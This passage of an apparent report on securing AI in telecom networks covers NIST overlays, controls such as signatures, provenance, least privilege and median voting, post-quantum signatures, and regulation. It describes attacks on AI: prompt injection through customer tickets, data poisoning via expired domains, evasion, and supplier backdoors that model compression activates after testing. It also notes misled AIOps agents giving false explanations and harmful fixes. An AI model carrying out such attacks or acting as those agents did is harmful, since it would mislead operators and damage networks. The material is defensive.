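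NIST has been preparing its own guidance as overlays, which are selections of controls adapted to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The project is well behind schedule. NIST had intended to publish the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026, the newest text on the project page was still a January outline that covers only predictive AI.

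In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, which is close to the weak conclusion. It then matches known attacks on AI with controls in the catalogue, identifies which of these the organisation should already have, and adapts them to the intended use. One of the two intended uses is predicting equipment failures from sensor data, which is similar to predicting cable corrosion from soil moisture.

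The outline works through 11 controls as examples, five from the moderate baseline and six from elsewhere in the catalogue. NIST leaves the wording of each control's requirements unchanged, but adds explanations of how to apply them to AI and, in one case, suggests when to scan for weaknesses. For limited permissions, for example, NIST advises giving each training process its own identity and restricting it to the data it needs.

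These examples suggest that securing AI is much like securing information, but they are a small part of an unfinished list. They also concern predictive AI, which is the easier case because much of its input is numerical. One explanation recommends checking input for system commands, much as programs detect SQL injection, but that would protect a language model poorly. NIST has asked reviewers whether AI needs controls missing from the catalogue, so it has not settled whether the existing ones are sufficient.

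NIST's classification of attacks on AI is also changing. The outline relies on the 2025 edition, but in November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agents and has a new index for them. Any overlay that follows the 2025 edition will therefore need review before an operator applies it to an agent that repairs the network.

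Smith and Ingram's survey contains no counts, but it gives a reason to distrust a high figure for the percentage of controls that AI and conventional systems share. They find that traditional security assessments often overlook risks specific to AI, and they describe weak points in models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware. For example, developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on smaller equipment, and researchers have built models in which this step activates a hidden fault.

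Suppose an operator buys such a model, checks the supplier's signature and tests the full-size version thoroughly. The model passes, but the operator then activates the fault by compressing the model to run at a base station. Testing software in the form in which it will run is an ordinary precaution, and NIST's catalogue has long included testing. But an assessor who does not know that compression can change a model's behaviour in this way may test the wrong version.

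### How the attacks compare

The table lists the main attacks roughly in order of the access they require, starting with those that can use a channel the operator has to leave open. An attacker who has already broken in often gains little from the target's use of AI, except that altered weights are hard to find.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Conventional counterpart | What is new with AI |
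|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A way to submit text, such as a ticket or a web request that ends up in a log | SQL injection; a false fault report that deceives an engineer | No known equivalent of a parameterised query; ordinary sentences can trigger any action the agent's tools allow |
| Poisoning through contributed data | A phone, customer account or other source that supplies training data | Slowly raising a baseline that a formula calculates from recent traffic | The error is spread across weights that people cannot read, and removing it usually takes retraining |
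| Evasion | Influence over the input, plus a copy of the model or enough of its answers to build a substitute | False data injection that passes a consistency check | Small changes to many inputs can add up to a wrong answer, and the attacker can calculate them on a substitute model |
| Malicious code in a model file | Control of a file that the operator downloads | An infected software package | Very little, though staff may treat the file as harmless data |
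| Backdoor in a purchased model | The supplier's position, or control of the training | Hidden code in a supplier's program | Reviewers have no suspicious line of code to find, and compression may activate the fault after testing |
| False requests with a stolen key | A customer's or program's key | The same attack on a conventional program | A request in everyday language can hide a harmful change more easily than a fixed form can |
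| Altered weights | Write access to the model, or a program on the same vulnerable hardware | A changed threshold in a settings file | One wrong number among millions is very hard to notice by inspection |
| Altered output | Access to the screen's software or the link that carries the result | Stuxnet's replay of normal readings | Little in the attack itself, though a fluent explanation can make a false result more convincing |

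## Controls that protect any system that uses data

A shared control is a security measure that protects both AI applications and conventional systems. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) issued joint advice with the FBI and cyber security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK on securing the data used by AI systems. Nearly all of its ten practices, such as digital signatures, access control and secure storage, would also suit a payroll system. For technical detail, the advice often refers readers to NIST's general publications, including its catalogue of controls and its standards for signatures.

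Each of these controls also lets something through, and an operator needs to know what that is before relying on it.

### Authenticated sources and links

With mutual authentication, the counter and the management system each prove their identity with a key before they exchange readings. The link then protects every message from alteration in transit. This stops an outsider from sending readings in the counter's name. Older networks accept false SS7 messages because they lack mutual authentication. When base stations train a model together, it also keeps out fake participants without a key.

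Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, acknowledge that the mobile standards body 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance, which specifies Open RAN's interfaces, already provide for secure transport, mutual authentication and integrity checks. They argue that these measures mainly protect components one at a time. An authenticated xApp may still read data it doesn't need, or start misbehaving months after the operator approved it.

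They argue for zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. The check covers who is asking, what they may do, and whether their device or software is in good condition. Katsis and colleagues warn that operators cannot simply copy the methods used in office networks, because a radio controller has so little time. If a check took 8 milliseconds and the decision took 3, an xApp on a 10-millisecond cycle would miss its deadline. A controller could instead check an xApp thoroughly when it connects and issue a permit that expires after a few minutes, but a hijacked xApp would keep its access until then.

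Authentication does not stop a genuine source from sending false information. A subscriber's own phone can report a false base station's signal, and a real customer can submit a misleading ticket.

### Signed data, software and models

A digital signature stays with a file, so it continues to protect the data after the file has left a secure link. The NSA advises signing the original version of a data set and having anyone who changes it sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database. In conventional systems, a base station can likewise reject a software update that lacks the supplier's signature, and the power-saving program can reject a new threshold that no authorised engineer has signed.

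Hashes can also reveal when someone has replaced training data hosted on the web. Many large training collections are lists of web addresses, and the files stay on other people's sites. When a site's owner lets its domain expire, anyone can buy the domain and replace the files. NSA estimates that an attacker could often buy enough domains to poison a collection for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. An operator whose AI assistant learns from equipment manuals could face the same problem if a supplier goes out of business and its domain expires.

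To prevent this, whoever compiles the list records a hash of each file, and whoever downloads the file discards it if the hash no longer matches. The check takes little computation and requires no knowledge of machine learning. It doesn't work for pages that change legitimately, such as discussion forums, because there is no approved version to compare them with.

A file that was already flawed when it was signed will also pass every signature check, as in the case of a backdoored xApp signed by its supplier. Checking a model file when it loads will not reveal bits that a Rowhammer attack later flips in memory, so the operator would have to repeat the check while the model runs.

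### What the December 2026 findings mean for signatures

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. Three days earlier, NSA (2026) had advised owners of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

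A signature is useful only if nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. If one of the weaknesses affects a signature method, someone who can exploit it could sign a false reading of 10 in the counter's name without breaking into the counter. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect any signature method, so there is no basis for concluding that existing signatures are worthless. An operator that stopped checking them would accept forged readings even from people with no mathematical skill.

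Neither company sees an immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports a similar view from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use, but he expects it to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. That should reassure telecom operators less than bank customers, because the intruders in operators' networks have included groups that governments link to foreign states.

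Progress on encryption can hide a lack of progress on signatures. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. But *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes the head of the security company Artemis as saying that 95% of the certificates it sees among its customers still use the older RSA-2048 method and none are post-quantum. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. An operator may therefore have protected its traffic against future eavesdropping but done nothing to prevent future forgery. gHale also quotes the security executive Keenan Skelly, who stressed that nobody had broken RSA.

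An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, but a forged reading has to pass a signature check when it arrives. Replacing the signature method before anyone can forge it therefore protects new readings. Archives remain at risk, because someone who learned in 2030 to forge today's signatures could create a site record dated 2026. The operator can prevent this by re-signing the whole archive with a post-quantum method while it still trusts the old signatures.

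Equipment in the field is the hardest part. A base station may check updates to its firmware (its built-in software) with a method that the manufacturer fixed at the factory. According to gHale's account of the NSA advice, such methods may be difficult or impossible to update, so buyers should ask for quantum-resistant ones from the start and plan to replace some equipment. If a base station accepted a forged update, the attacker would control every counter on it, whether or not AI read them.

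Newer methods can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature method, though no system in use was affected. Martin also mentions separate Anthropic research on a theoretical quantum attack against the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness depends on agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly, rather than on faith in any single algorithm. For the mast, this could mean labelling each reading with the signature method it uses. After the changeover, the management system must reject readings with the old label, or a forger will choose the weaker method.

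Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their migration in the first half of 2027. The discovery has not changed the UK timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to migrate their highest-priority systems.

### Provenance records

NSA recommends keeping a signed ledger of where data came from and what has happened to it. People can add entries but cannot change or delete existing ones. If an engineer corrects a mast's coordinates, the old entry stays and the new one carries the engineer's name.

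A record of where data came from and which models used it is most useful after somebody has found a problem. An operator that discovers one wrong coordinate can look up which import it came from and check the other 300 masts in the same file. If a customer account turns out to belong to an attacker, the operator can list every ticket from that account and every model that was trained on them. Without the record, it might have to discard far more data and retrain more models than necessary.

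Provenance also helps with honest mistakes. NSA gives the example of a data source switching from miles to kilometres without the model's training data reflecting the change. On the mast, a software update might make a counter report megabytes per second instead of megabits. A load of 70 would then appear as 8.75, and the mast would power down even though the reading was authentic, correctly signed and accurate. If each reading carried its unit, the program could convert or reject it.

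False content can have an accurate history. NSA notes that content credentials, which are signed details about a file's origin and edits, help establish where the file came from but cannot by themselves show whether its content is true. A ledger that nobody may edit also conflicts with the need to delete old material, which NSA acknowledges will sometimes arise. One compromise is to delete the item and keep only its hash and the reason for its removal.

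### Access control and separation of duty

Access control limits who can read or change each item. In a conventional system, a technician may be able to read the mast's counters but not edit the threshold. An AI application has more items to protect, including its training data, weights, developer instructions and any documents it can retrieve.

The details of these permissions matter in Open RAN. In the evasion experiments by Gajjar and colleagues, a malicious application caused harm because it could write to the database that supplied the victim's input. Katsis and colleagues find gaps in current guidance on exactly what outside applications may do and on how operators buy and install them. An energy-saving rApp, for example, could have permission to read the load in one region and propose putting certain cells to sleep, but it would have no reason to write to the table of measurements.

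Separation of duty applies to models much as it does to payments. One person can approve the training data, another can test the finished model and a third can release it. This makes sabotage by a single insider harder, but it fails if the three collude or if an intruder steals enough passwords. It also does little to stop an outsider who uses a channel open to everyone.

### Privileges of a system that reads strangers' text

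Least privilege means giving a program or person only the permissions that the task requires. For example, a web form that accepts fault reports needs permission only to add tickets to the database. If the form has only that permission, an attacker who injects SQL commands through it cannot read or change the register of masts.

A language-model agent needs stricter controls because the text it reads can influence how it uses its permissions. David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a ticket-reading agent can look up any customer's account and restart any base station, its designers should ask whether they could accept an attacker doing both.

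The rule he quotes from Willison and Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text, covers text from only one person. If several people supply text, the safest extension is for the model to keep only the permissions that they all have. The table applies this to an agent that reads tickets from two customers, Anna and Ben.

| What the agent has read | What it may still do |
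|---|---|
| No tickets | Look up any account, read counters, restart equipment |
| Anna's ticket | Look up Anna's account |
| Anna's and Ben's tickets | Look up neither account |

If the agent could still open Anna's account after reading Ben's ticket, Ben could write a ticket that made it reveal her details.

Biba's low-water-mark policy is similar, but it ranks all levels in a single order. Anna and Ben would both be at the lowest level, so a program that had read Ben's ticket could still write to Anna's file. Biba's policy also addresses only damage to data and lets a program read data at any level. The newer rule restricts reading too, which matters because an attacker may want a misled agent to leak information.

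A program under Biba's policy regains its old level when it restarts. The equivalent for an agent is a new session that contains none of the earlier text. A summary or saved memory carried over from the earlier session may contain the attacker's words, so a session that loads one should start with the reduced privileges. The planted memories that Microsoft found would survive a restart that cleared only the conversation.

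Applied strictly, the rule would prevent an agent from repairing any fault that a customer had described. An operator can avoid this by splitting the job between two agents. The first, which has no tools, reads the ticket and fills in a form with a mast number and one of ten fault types. Conventional software then checks that the mast exists and is near the customer. The second agent, which can order repairs, sees only the form. An attacker can still cause the first agent to fill in the form incorrectly, but cannot give the second agent instructions. The form also leaves out details that may help with the repair, such as that the fault only happens when it rains.

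### Range and plausibility checks

A range check rejects impossible values, such as negative traffic or a load greater than the link can carry. A plausibility check compares a possible value with other information, such as the previous reading or the usual load at that hour. Both checks have long caught typing errors, faulty sensors and crude attacks in conventional systems.

AI applications give operators a further reason to use these controls. Van der Vorst and colleagues point out that a model will produce an answer even for input outside the range on which its developers trained and tested it. It extends a mathematical pattern with no evidence that the pattern still holds. If the mast's forecasting model has learned from nights with loads between 5 and 90 Mbit/s, its forecast after a reading of 400 Mbit/s during a festival could be nonsense. The operator can use conventional software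 to keep the mast on whenever the load is outside the tested range, which guards against both crude manipulation and real but unexpected loads.

A range check does not catch a false value that falls within the permitted range. Van der Vorst and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stuck a short strip of tape on a speed sign that read 35, and a Tesla read it as 80. Both are ordinary speed limits, so a range check would have accepted either, though a comparison with a map might have exposed the error. Van der Vorst and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows a security system's exact rules can search them for gaps. Keeping the rules secret makes the search harder but does not remove the gaps.

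Range checks do not apply to free text. A program can verify that the mast named in a ticket exists, but not most of what the customer says about the fault.

### Independent redundant sources

Comparing several sources can expose a false reading that looks plausible on its own. Suppose an operator has five separate readings of the mast's load: 68, 70, 71, 5 and 5. The two fives are false. The mean is 43.8, so a program that used it would power the mast down. The median is 68, so a program that used it would leave the mast on. If the attacker also replaces the 68 with a 5, three of the five readings are false, the median falls to 5, and the program powers the mast down.

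With 2*f* + 1 independent sources, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest readings even if *f* readings are false. Three sources can therefore withstand one false reading, and five can withstand two. The median has *f* readings on each side of it. For it to be lower than every honest reading, the median and the *f* readings below it would all have to be false, which would take one more false reading than the attacker has. The same argument shows that the median can't be higher than every honest reading.

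Even with this guarantee, false readings can move the median across a threshold. If the honest readings are 48, 51 and 53, their median is 51. Adding two false readings of 5 lowers the median to 48, which is an honest reading but is below the threshold of 50. A program that uses the median therefore needs a safety margin close to the threshold.

The guarantee also depends on the readings being independent. If one supplier's software produces three of the five readings, a single malicious update can falsify all three. So can an intruder on a network path that three readings share. The operator should therefore count how many readings one attacker could falsify together, however many devices produce them.

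Even without an attacker, sources that share software are much more likely to be wrong together. If each of five independent sources is wrong 1% of the time, three or more will be wrong together about once in 100,000 readings. If three of the five rely on the same software, and that software is wrong 1% of the time, this will happen about once in 100 readings.

Grouping the readings by supplier can repair some of the damage. Suppose the shared supplier's three readings are all 5 and the other two are 70 and 71. The operator first takes the median of the supplier's readings, which is 5, and then the median of 5, 70 and 71, which is 70, so the mast stays on. However, the five devices now count as only three sources, so the median can withstand only one corrupt supplier.

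The same reasoning applies to AI models that check one another. Van der Vorst and colleagues warn that two identical AI systems will make the same error on the same input, so the second adds no protection. They suggest using a separately built system or an older version. An older version may also predate a poisoning attack. Using different models helps less against evasion, because input changes that mislead one model often mislead another, and it doesn't help at all if every model reads the same false counters.

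The NSA suggests trusting a statement from the web only when many different sites repeat it, which forces an attacker to corrupt many sites. An operator could require several engineers to confirm a repair instruction before an AI assistant may retrieve it. The assistant could then retrieve fewer instructions for rare faults, because few engineers have seen those faults.

Van der Vorst and colleagues also propose testing the diagnosis of a fault by having the system repeat its analysis, each time leaving out the data from a different part of the network. If the system attributes the fault to a software update only when the data includes one error log, an engineer should look closely at that log. The diagnosis may still be correct, because some faults leave traces in only one place.

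### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a value calculated from its own data and the previous entry's value. In a simplified version, the value starts at 0. For each new reading, the program multiplies the previous value by 10, adds the reading, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The table shows this calculation for four readings of a mast's traffic, with and without the second reading.

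| Reading | Value in the full log | Value if someone deletes the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 70 | 11 | (deleted) |
| 45 | 58 | 83 |
| 41 | 39 | 95 |

The full log ends in 39 and the shortened one in 95, so an auditor who knows the correct final value will notice the deletion. A real chain uses a cryptographic hash instead of this simple arithmetic.

An intruder who controls the log can recalculate the whole chain, so the operator must regularly copy the latest value to a place the intruder cannot reach. The intruder can still rewrite anything added since the last copy. A chain also does not restore deleted entries. The Salt Typhoon intruders wiped logs, and operators would have needed copies of the full logs to recover them.

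For an AI application, the log should record the model's version, inputs, outputs and tool use. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to reproduce a wrong decision after the next update. But a log preserves whatever the system wrote in it, including false explanations like those in the AIOps experiments.

### Monitoring

Monitoring compares what a system is doing now with what it normally does. In a conventional network, it might flag an account that changes 40 thresholds at 3 a.m. For a model, NSA recommends watching inputs and outputs and comparing the statistics of new data with those of the training data. If the share of tickets that a model sends to the power team falls from 12% to 4% in a week, someone should investigate the cause.

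NSA also offers a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick results. The rule is a reasonable first guess, but relying on it is dangerous. The Boiling Frog attack on a backbone detector worked because it was slow, and staff who followed the rule would probably mistake a baseline that rises by 4% a day for drift. Staff therefore need to investigate slow changes too, by comparing current data with a fixed reference that the attacker cannot change.

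Adding clean training data may dilute ordinary errors, but an operator should not count on it against a backdoor. NSA suggests it as a way to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but when Souly and colleagues later used 100 times as many clean examples, their backdoor remained almost as effective.

Van der Vorst and colleagues point out that an operator can continually run drills on a copy of a model that controls the network, for example by feeding it false information. Rehearsing the same situation with a control room full of people is much harder. The operator could use drills on the copy to learn whether its monitoring notices three false load readings, or only two.

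Monitoring usually detects an attack after it has begun, and it produces false alarms. It also fails when it relies on the same falsified data as the monitored system.

### Clean backups and rollback

A backup lets an operator return to data, settings or a model from before an attack. The copies have to be out of the intruder's reach, and the oldest has to predate the attack. In the example of the slowly rising baseline, the flood arrives on day 19. If the operator keeps only the last 14 daily copies, the oldest is from day 5, when the baseline had already risen from 100 to 117. Also keeping one copy a month for a year would take little space and give the operator a copy from before the baseline began to rise.

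The operator should keep each released version of a model, together with the data and settings that produced it. Restoring an old version takes far less time than retraining, so the operator can use the old model while it retrains. Some tasks have an even simpler fallback. For example, an operator that distrusts its power-saving model can leave every mast on and pay for the extra electricity.

Rollback can also help an attacker. In the AIOps experiments, one of the harmful "fixes" was a return to an older program version with a known security flaw. An operator should therefore keep a list of versions that are still safe and use conventional software to block rollbacks to any others. Rollback also fails if every version has the fault, as when the supplier planted a backdoor from the start.

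### Supplier checks

NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate from the provider of a data set or model that it is free from known compromised data. The certificate covers only what the provider knows, so an honest provider may have missed compromised data, and it offers no protection against a dishonest provider, who will sign anyway. It mainly helps the buyer hold the provider responsible afterwards.

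Checks that the operator can run itself provide better evidence. Katsis and colleagues fault an earlier survey of Open RAN for omitting several, including reproducible builds, standard test data and records of how a model was trained. In a reproducible build, someone recompiles the supplier's source code and confirms that the result is identical to the delivered program. This shows that nobody added anything between the source code and the product. Reproducing a model is harder because training often involves random steps and needs the supplier's data and a great deal of computing power. Test data helps, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless the tests happen to include its trigger.

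The questions should also cover hardware. Katsis and colleagues note that several operators may share the computers that an Open RAN network runs on. An operator that rents one of these computers needs to know who else can run programs on it and whether the provider has turned on memory error correction.

### How strict the controls should be

No operator can apply every control at full strength to every system. Operators can set priorities using the risk factors that Van der Vorst and colleagues developed for AI, which treat risk as probability multiplied by effect. Autonomy and predictability influence the probability that something goes wrong, while damage and scope determine how bad the effect is. The researchers score characteristics under each factor from 1 to 10 and accept that people may disagree about the exact weights.

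| Factor | Low score | High score | Controls that matter most when the score is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Trained once; a person acts on the advice | Learns continuously; acts directly | Provenance, monitoring, rollback |
| Predictability | Explainable; fully tested; trusted input | Opaque; untested; unrestricted input | Range checks, varied redundant sources |
| Damage | Adjusts one parameter | Controls traffic or the network's set-up | Least privilege, separation of duty |
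| Scope | One phone or isolated station | Central system with no substitute | Hard limits, backups, supplier checks |

The scores come from the study, while the last column is an inference from how the controls work. A high predictability score means the system is hard to predict.

They modelled their scoring method on an older one by Fine and Kinney, which multiplies scores for probability, exposure (how often the situation arises) and effect. Suppose a system makes a certain kind of decision daily, which scores 6 for exposure, and the operator considers a wrong one unusual but possible, which scores 3 for probability. If the mistake powers down one mast and costs a few thousand dollars, the effect scores 3. The total is 3 × 6 × 3 = 54, which calls for attention but no immediate action. If an agent makes the mistake in the core network and costs the operator more than a million dollars,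 the effect scores 40 and the total is 720. Under this method, an operator should consider stopping the activity when the total is above 320.

Controls can lower the total. If hard limits and independent readings make a wrong decision highly unlikely, the probability score falls to 0.5 and the total to 120, which calls for simple further measures. The operator could also reduce the effect of a wrong decision by letting the agent change only one region at a time.

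These figures suit accidents better than attacks, because an attacker tries to cause unlikely events and prefers systems where the effect is large. When the scores are uncertain, Van der Vorst and colleagues suggest using the most pessimistic value to assess the maximum risk. This seems right wherever outsiders can influence the input.

They also warn that risks can reinforce each other. An unlocked door or a disabled burglar alarm does little harm if the other safeguard works, but together they let a burglar in. Likewise, an operator that relies on its logs to make up for weak access control should make sure that the same administrator's password does not give access to both the logs and the access controls.

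The last table rates each control against the main types of manipulation. "Stops" means the control normally blocks the attack, "limits" means it makes the attack harder or less harmful, "reveals" means it can help staff notice the attack, and "repairs" means it helps them undo the damage. The ratings assume that the operator has set up the control properly, and are based on how each control works, not on a common test. No control stops misleading text or a supplier's backdoor, so an operator exposed to either has to combine several controls and restrict what the system can do.

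| Control | Changed data, model or output | Message from an impostor | False reading from a genuine source | Poisoning through an open channel | Misleading text for a language model | Supplier's backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sources and links | Limits | Stops | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| Signed data, software and models | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
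| Provenance records | Reveals | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs | No effect |
| Access control and separation of duty | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Range and plausibility checks | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits |
| Independent redundant sources | Limits | Limits | Stops a minority | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Tamper-evident logs | Reveals | No effect | No effect | Repairs | Reveals | Reveals |
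| Monitoring | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals |
| Clean backups and rollback | Repairs | Repairs | No effect | Repairs | Repairs | No effect |
| Supplier checks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | Limits |

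## What telecom standards and laws require

Laws and standards prescribe some of the controls operators use, so operators do not choose all of them based on risk. Most of the binding rules apply equally to a ten-line script and a neural network. The rules written only for AI are newer, and in December 2026 those that matter most to operators were voluntary or not yet in force.

A standard is a published specification that companies agree to follow, mainly so that their equipment works together. Following it is voluntary unless a law, a licence or a purchase contract requires it.

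### Rules that apply with or without AI

| Rule | Binding? | Who must follow it | What it demands for the integrity of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP's 5G security standard | Mainly through contracts | Equipment makers and operators | Authenticated, tamper-protected messages between network functions |
| O-RAN Alliance's security specifications | Mainly through contracts | Suppliers and operators of Open RAN equipment | Authenticated interfaces and signed applications |
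| NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive | Yes, through national laws | Public telecom operators of any size | Proportionate measures to protect the authenticity and integrity of data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, with most duties starting on 11 December 2027 | Makers of hardware and software | Products that protect data, commands and settings from unauthorised change |
| UK Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and its regulations | Yes | Public telecom providers | Measures against unauthorised changes to signals and stored data |

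Under 3GPP's standard, functions in the 5G core authenticate each other, and a central function issues access tokens that state which services each one may use. The same rules cover the NWDAF, the core's analytics function, which needs permission to collect data from other functions or fetch a trained model from another NWDAF. These measures keep out impostors but do not stop genuine phones from sending false measurements. Operators can also choose whether to switch on some protections, such as integrity protection for subscribers' traffic over the radio link, which equipment must support.

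The O-RAN Alliance has covered AI in more detail. Its threat analysis includes poisoned training data and altered models, and its security group has studied AI separately. But a threat analysis imposes no duties, so an operator that wants a supplier to prove where an xApp's training data came from should write that into the contract.

NIS2's wording is broad enough to cover data poisoning, although the directive does not mention it. Operators must manage risks to the data they store, transmit or process, which would include a model's training data. The directive lists minimum measures, such as backups, access control and supplier security, and leaves the details to national authorities and the operators themselves. An operator could therefore formally comply with good passwords and backups without checking the data used to train its traffic-forecasting model.

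UK law is more specific. The regulations require providers to keep a copy of the information they need to run the network, and an offline copy where that is proportionate. A government code of practice adds detailed technical guidance for large and medium-sized providers. The code is not directly binding, but the regulator, Ofcom, takes it into account and can ask providers to explain why they have not followed it. Providers that breach their legal duties can be fined up to 10% of their turnover.

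Automation can create gaps in existing laws. A UK rule, for example, requires providers to have a way to raise an immediate alert when someone manually changes a security-critical function. If a misled AI agent makes the same change in a closed loop, it is doubtful that the change counts as manual. Operators can close this gap by raising the alert for every such change, whether a person or a system makes it.

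### The American ruling of January 2025

The United States briefly imposed a broad security duty on telecom operators. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon break-ins, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecom regulator, issued a ruling based on CALEA, a 1994 wiretapping law. CALEA requires operators to ensure that interception within their "switching premises" takes place only with lawful authority. The FCC concluded that operators therefore had to protect their networks against all unlawful interception. It thought they were unlikely to manage this without basic measures such as strong passwords, multifactor authentication and role-based access, which it expected them to use throughout the company.

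The ruling was about eavesdropping, so it would have protected the integrity of data only indirectly. For example, a stronger password that keeps an intruder from listening to calls also keeps them from changing the mast's counters. The FCC also proposed rules that would have covered integrity directly, by requiring a wide range of providers to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their systems. It never published the proposal in the Federal Register, so the public comment period never began.

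In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposal. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives the majority's legal and practical reasons. On the law, the majority argued that CALEA covers live communications inside switching premises, whereas the ruling extended to stored data and the whole company. It also argued that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules adopted after public comment.

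The majority also called the duty vague and inflexible because it applied to every operator regardless of size or risk and did not say which weaknesses to fix first. The majority preferred cooperation, and pointed out that operators had agreed to install security updates faster, review who has access to their systems and share more information about threats. Carr added that officials in the previous administration had considered the ruling counterproductive.

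Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She supported cooperation but argued that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers who work for a state, and that without a binding standard, nobody could determine after the next breach which safeguards an operator should have had. She also noted that operators already had the duties the majority listed under other laws, and that none of these duties had dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited.

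The majority has the stronger legal argument, at least for the data in this report, because a wiretapping law would have to be read very broadly to cover a stored traffic reading, which is not a live conversation. Its practical argument is weaker. The evidence that cooperation worked comes largely from a letter by the operators' own trade associations. The FCC also acknowledges that the intruders used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which updates and better passwords are meant to fix.

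Some narrower duties remain, but none is a general duty to keep network measurements accurate. Publicly traded companies must disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, many states require reasonable protection of customer data, and submarine cable operators must have a plan for managing cyber risks.

### Rules written only for AI

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law on AI that could affect an operator's network. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs, for example when a ticket-sorting model learns from its own wrong labels.

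Few telecom systems are likely to fall under Article 15, however. In telecom networks, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure. A safety component, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a data centre, directly protects people, property or the physical infrastructure. The mast's model saves electricity, so it probably does not qualify. The Act's introductory text also excludes components used solely for cyber security, which would leave out a detector that only looks for attacks.

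The duties for this category were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. An operator that buys a safety system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 15 applying.

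ETSI's baseline requirements for AI are available now, but they are voluntary. ETSI published them in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Their 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Developers should document where public training data came from and publish hashes of the model files they release. Those who run the system should monitor its behaviour and be able to restore a known good state. A telecom operator could make these requirements binding on a supplier long before December 2027 by including them in a purchase contract.

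In the United States, the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), a panel of industry and public-safety experts, advises the FCC, including on AI in telecom networks. Its recommendations bind neither the FCC nor operators. In *CSRIC IX Tasks and Working Groups, June 2024* (2024), the FCC asked the ninth council for three reports on AI: one on threats to networks, one on ethical and practical use, and one on networks for public safety. The FCC also warned of poisoned data in these instructions. The council had never examined the security risks of AI before.

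The council approved the first report in June 2025. According to Communications Daily's *AI Emerging as a Top Priority for FCC and Broader Trump Administration* (2025), the report's main recommendation was to start with a secure foundation. Jason Hogg of Microsoft, who co-led the working group, said that companies should ask where their data comes from, who manages a model's creation and whether they trust that party. His co-leader, Vijay Gurbani of Vail Systems, stressed that models will sometimes be wrong, so operators need to work out the consequences of a false alarm or a missed attack. According to an extract quoted in Friedman's *FCC security advisory group recommends best practices for integrating AI* (2025), securing training data, models and their parameters is crucial.

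This advice supports the weak conclusion about continuity, that AI needs ordinary information security first. It helps less with data that arrives through a channel the operator has to leave open. The group dropped some topics for lack of time or expertise, and Gurbani suggested that a later council examine connected devices, such as sensors, in depth. The soil-moisture sensor that misled the cable-maintenance model is one such device.

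The ninth council held its last meeting on 24 March 2026. Its agenda (FCC, 2026) included votes on the public-safety report and on a report about 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026) lists manipulated algorithms among the risks in the 6G report. Ericsson, an equipment supplier that helped write the 6G report, summarises its recommendations in *FCC CSRIC Prepares for 6G Security*. One is that the industry should "formalize security standards" for using AI in critical communications infrastructure, which suggests that the council considered the existing standards insufficient.

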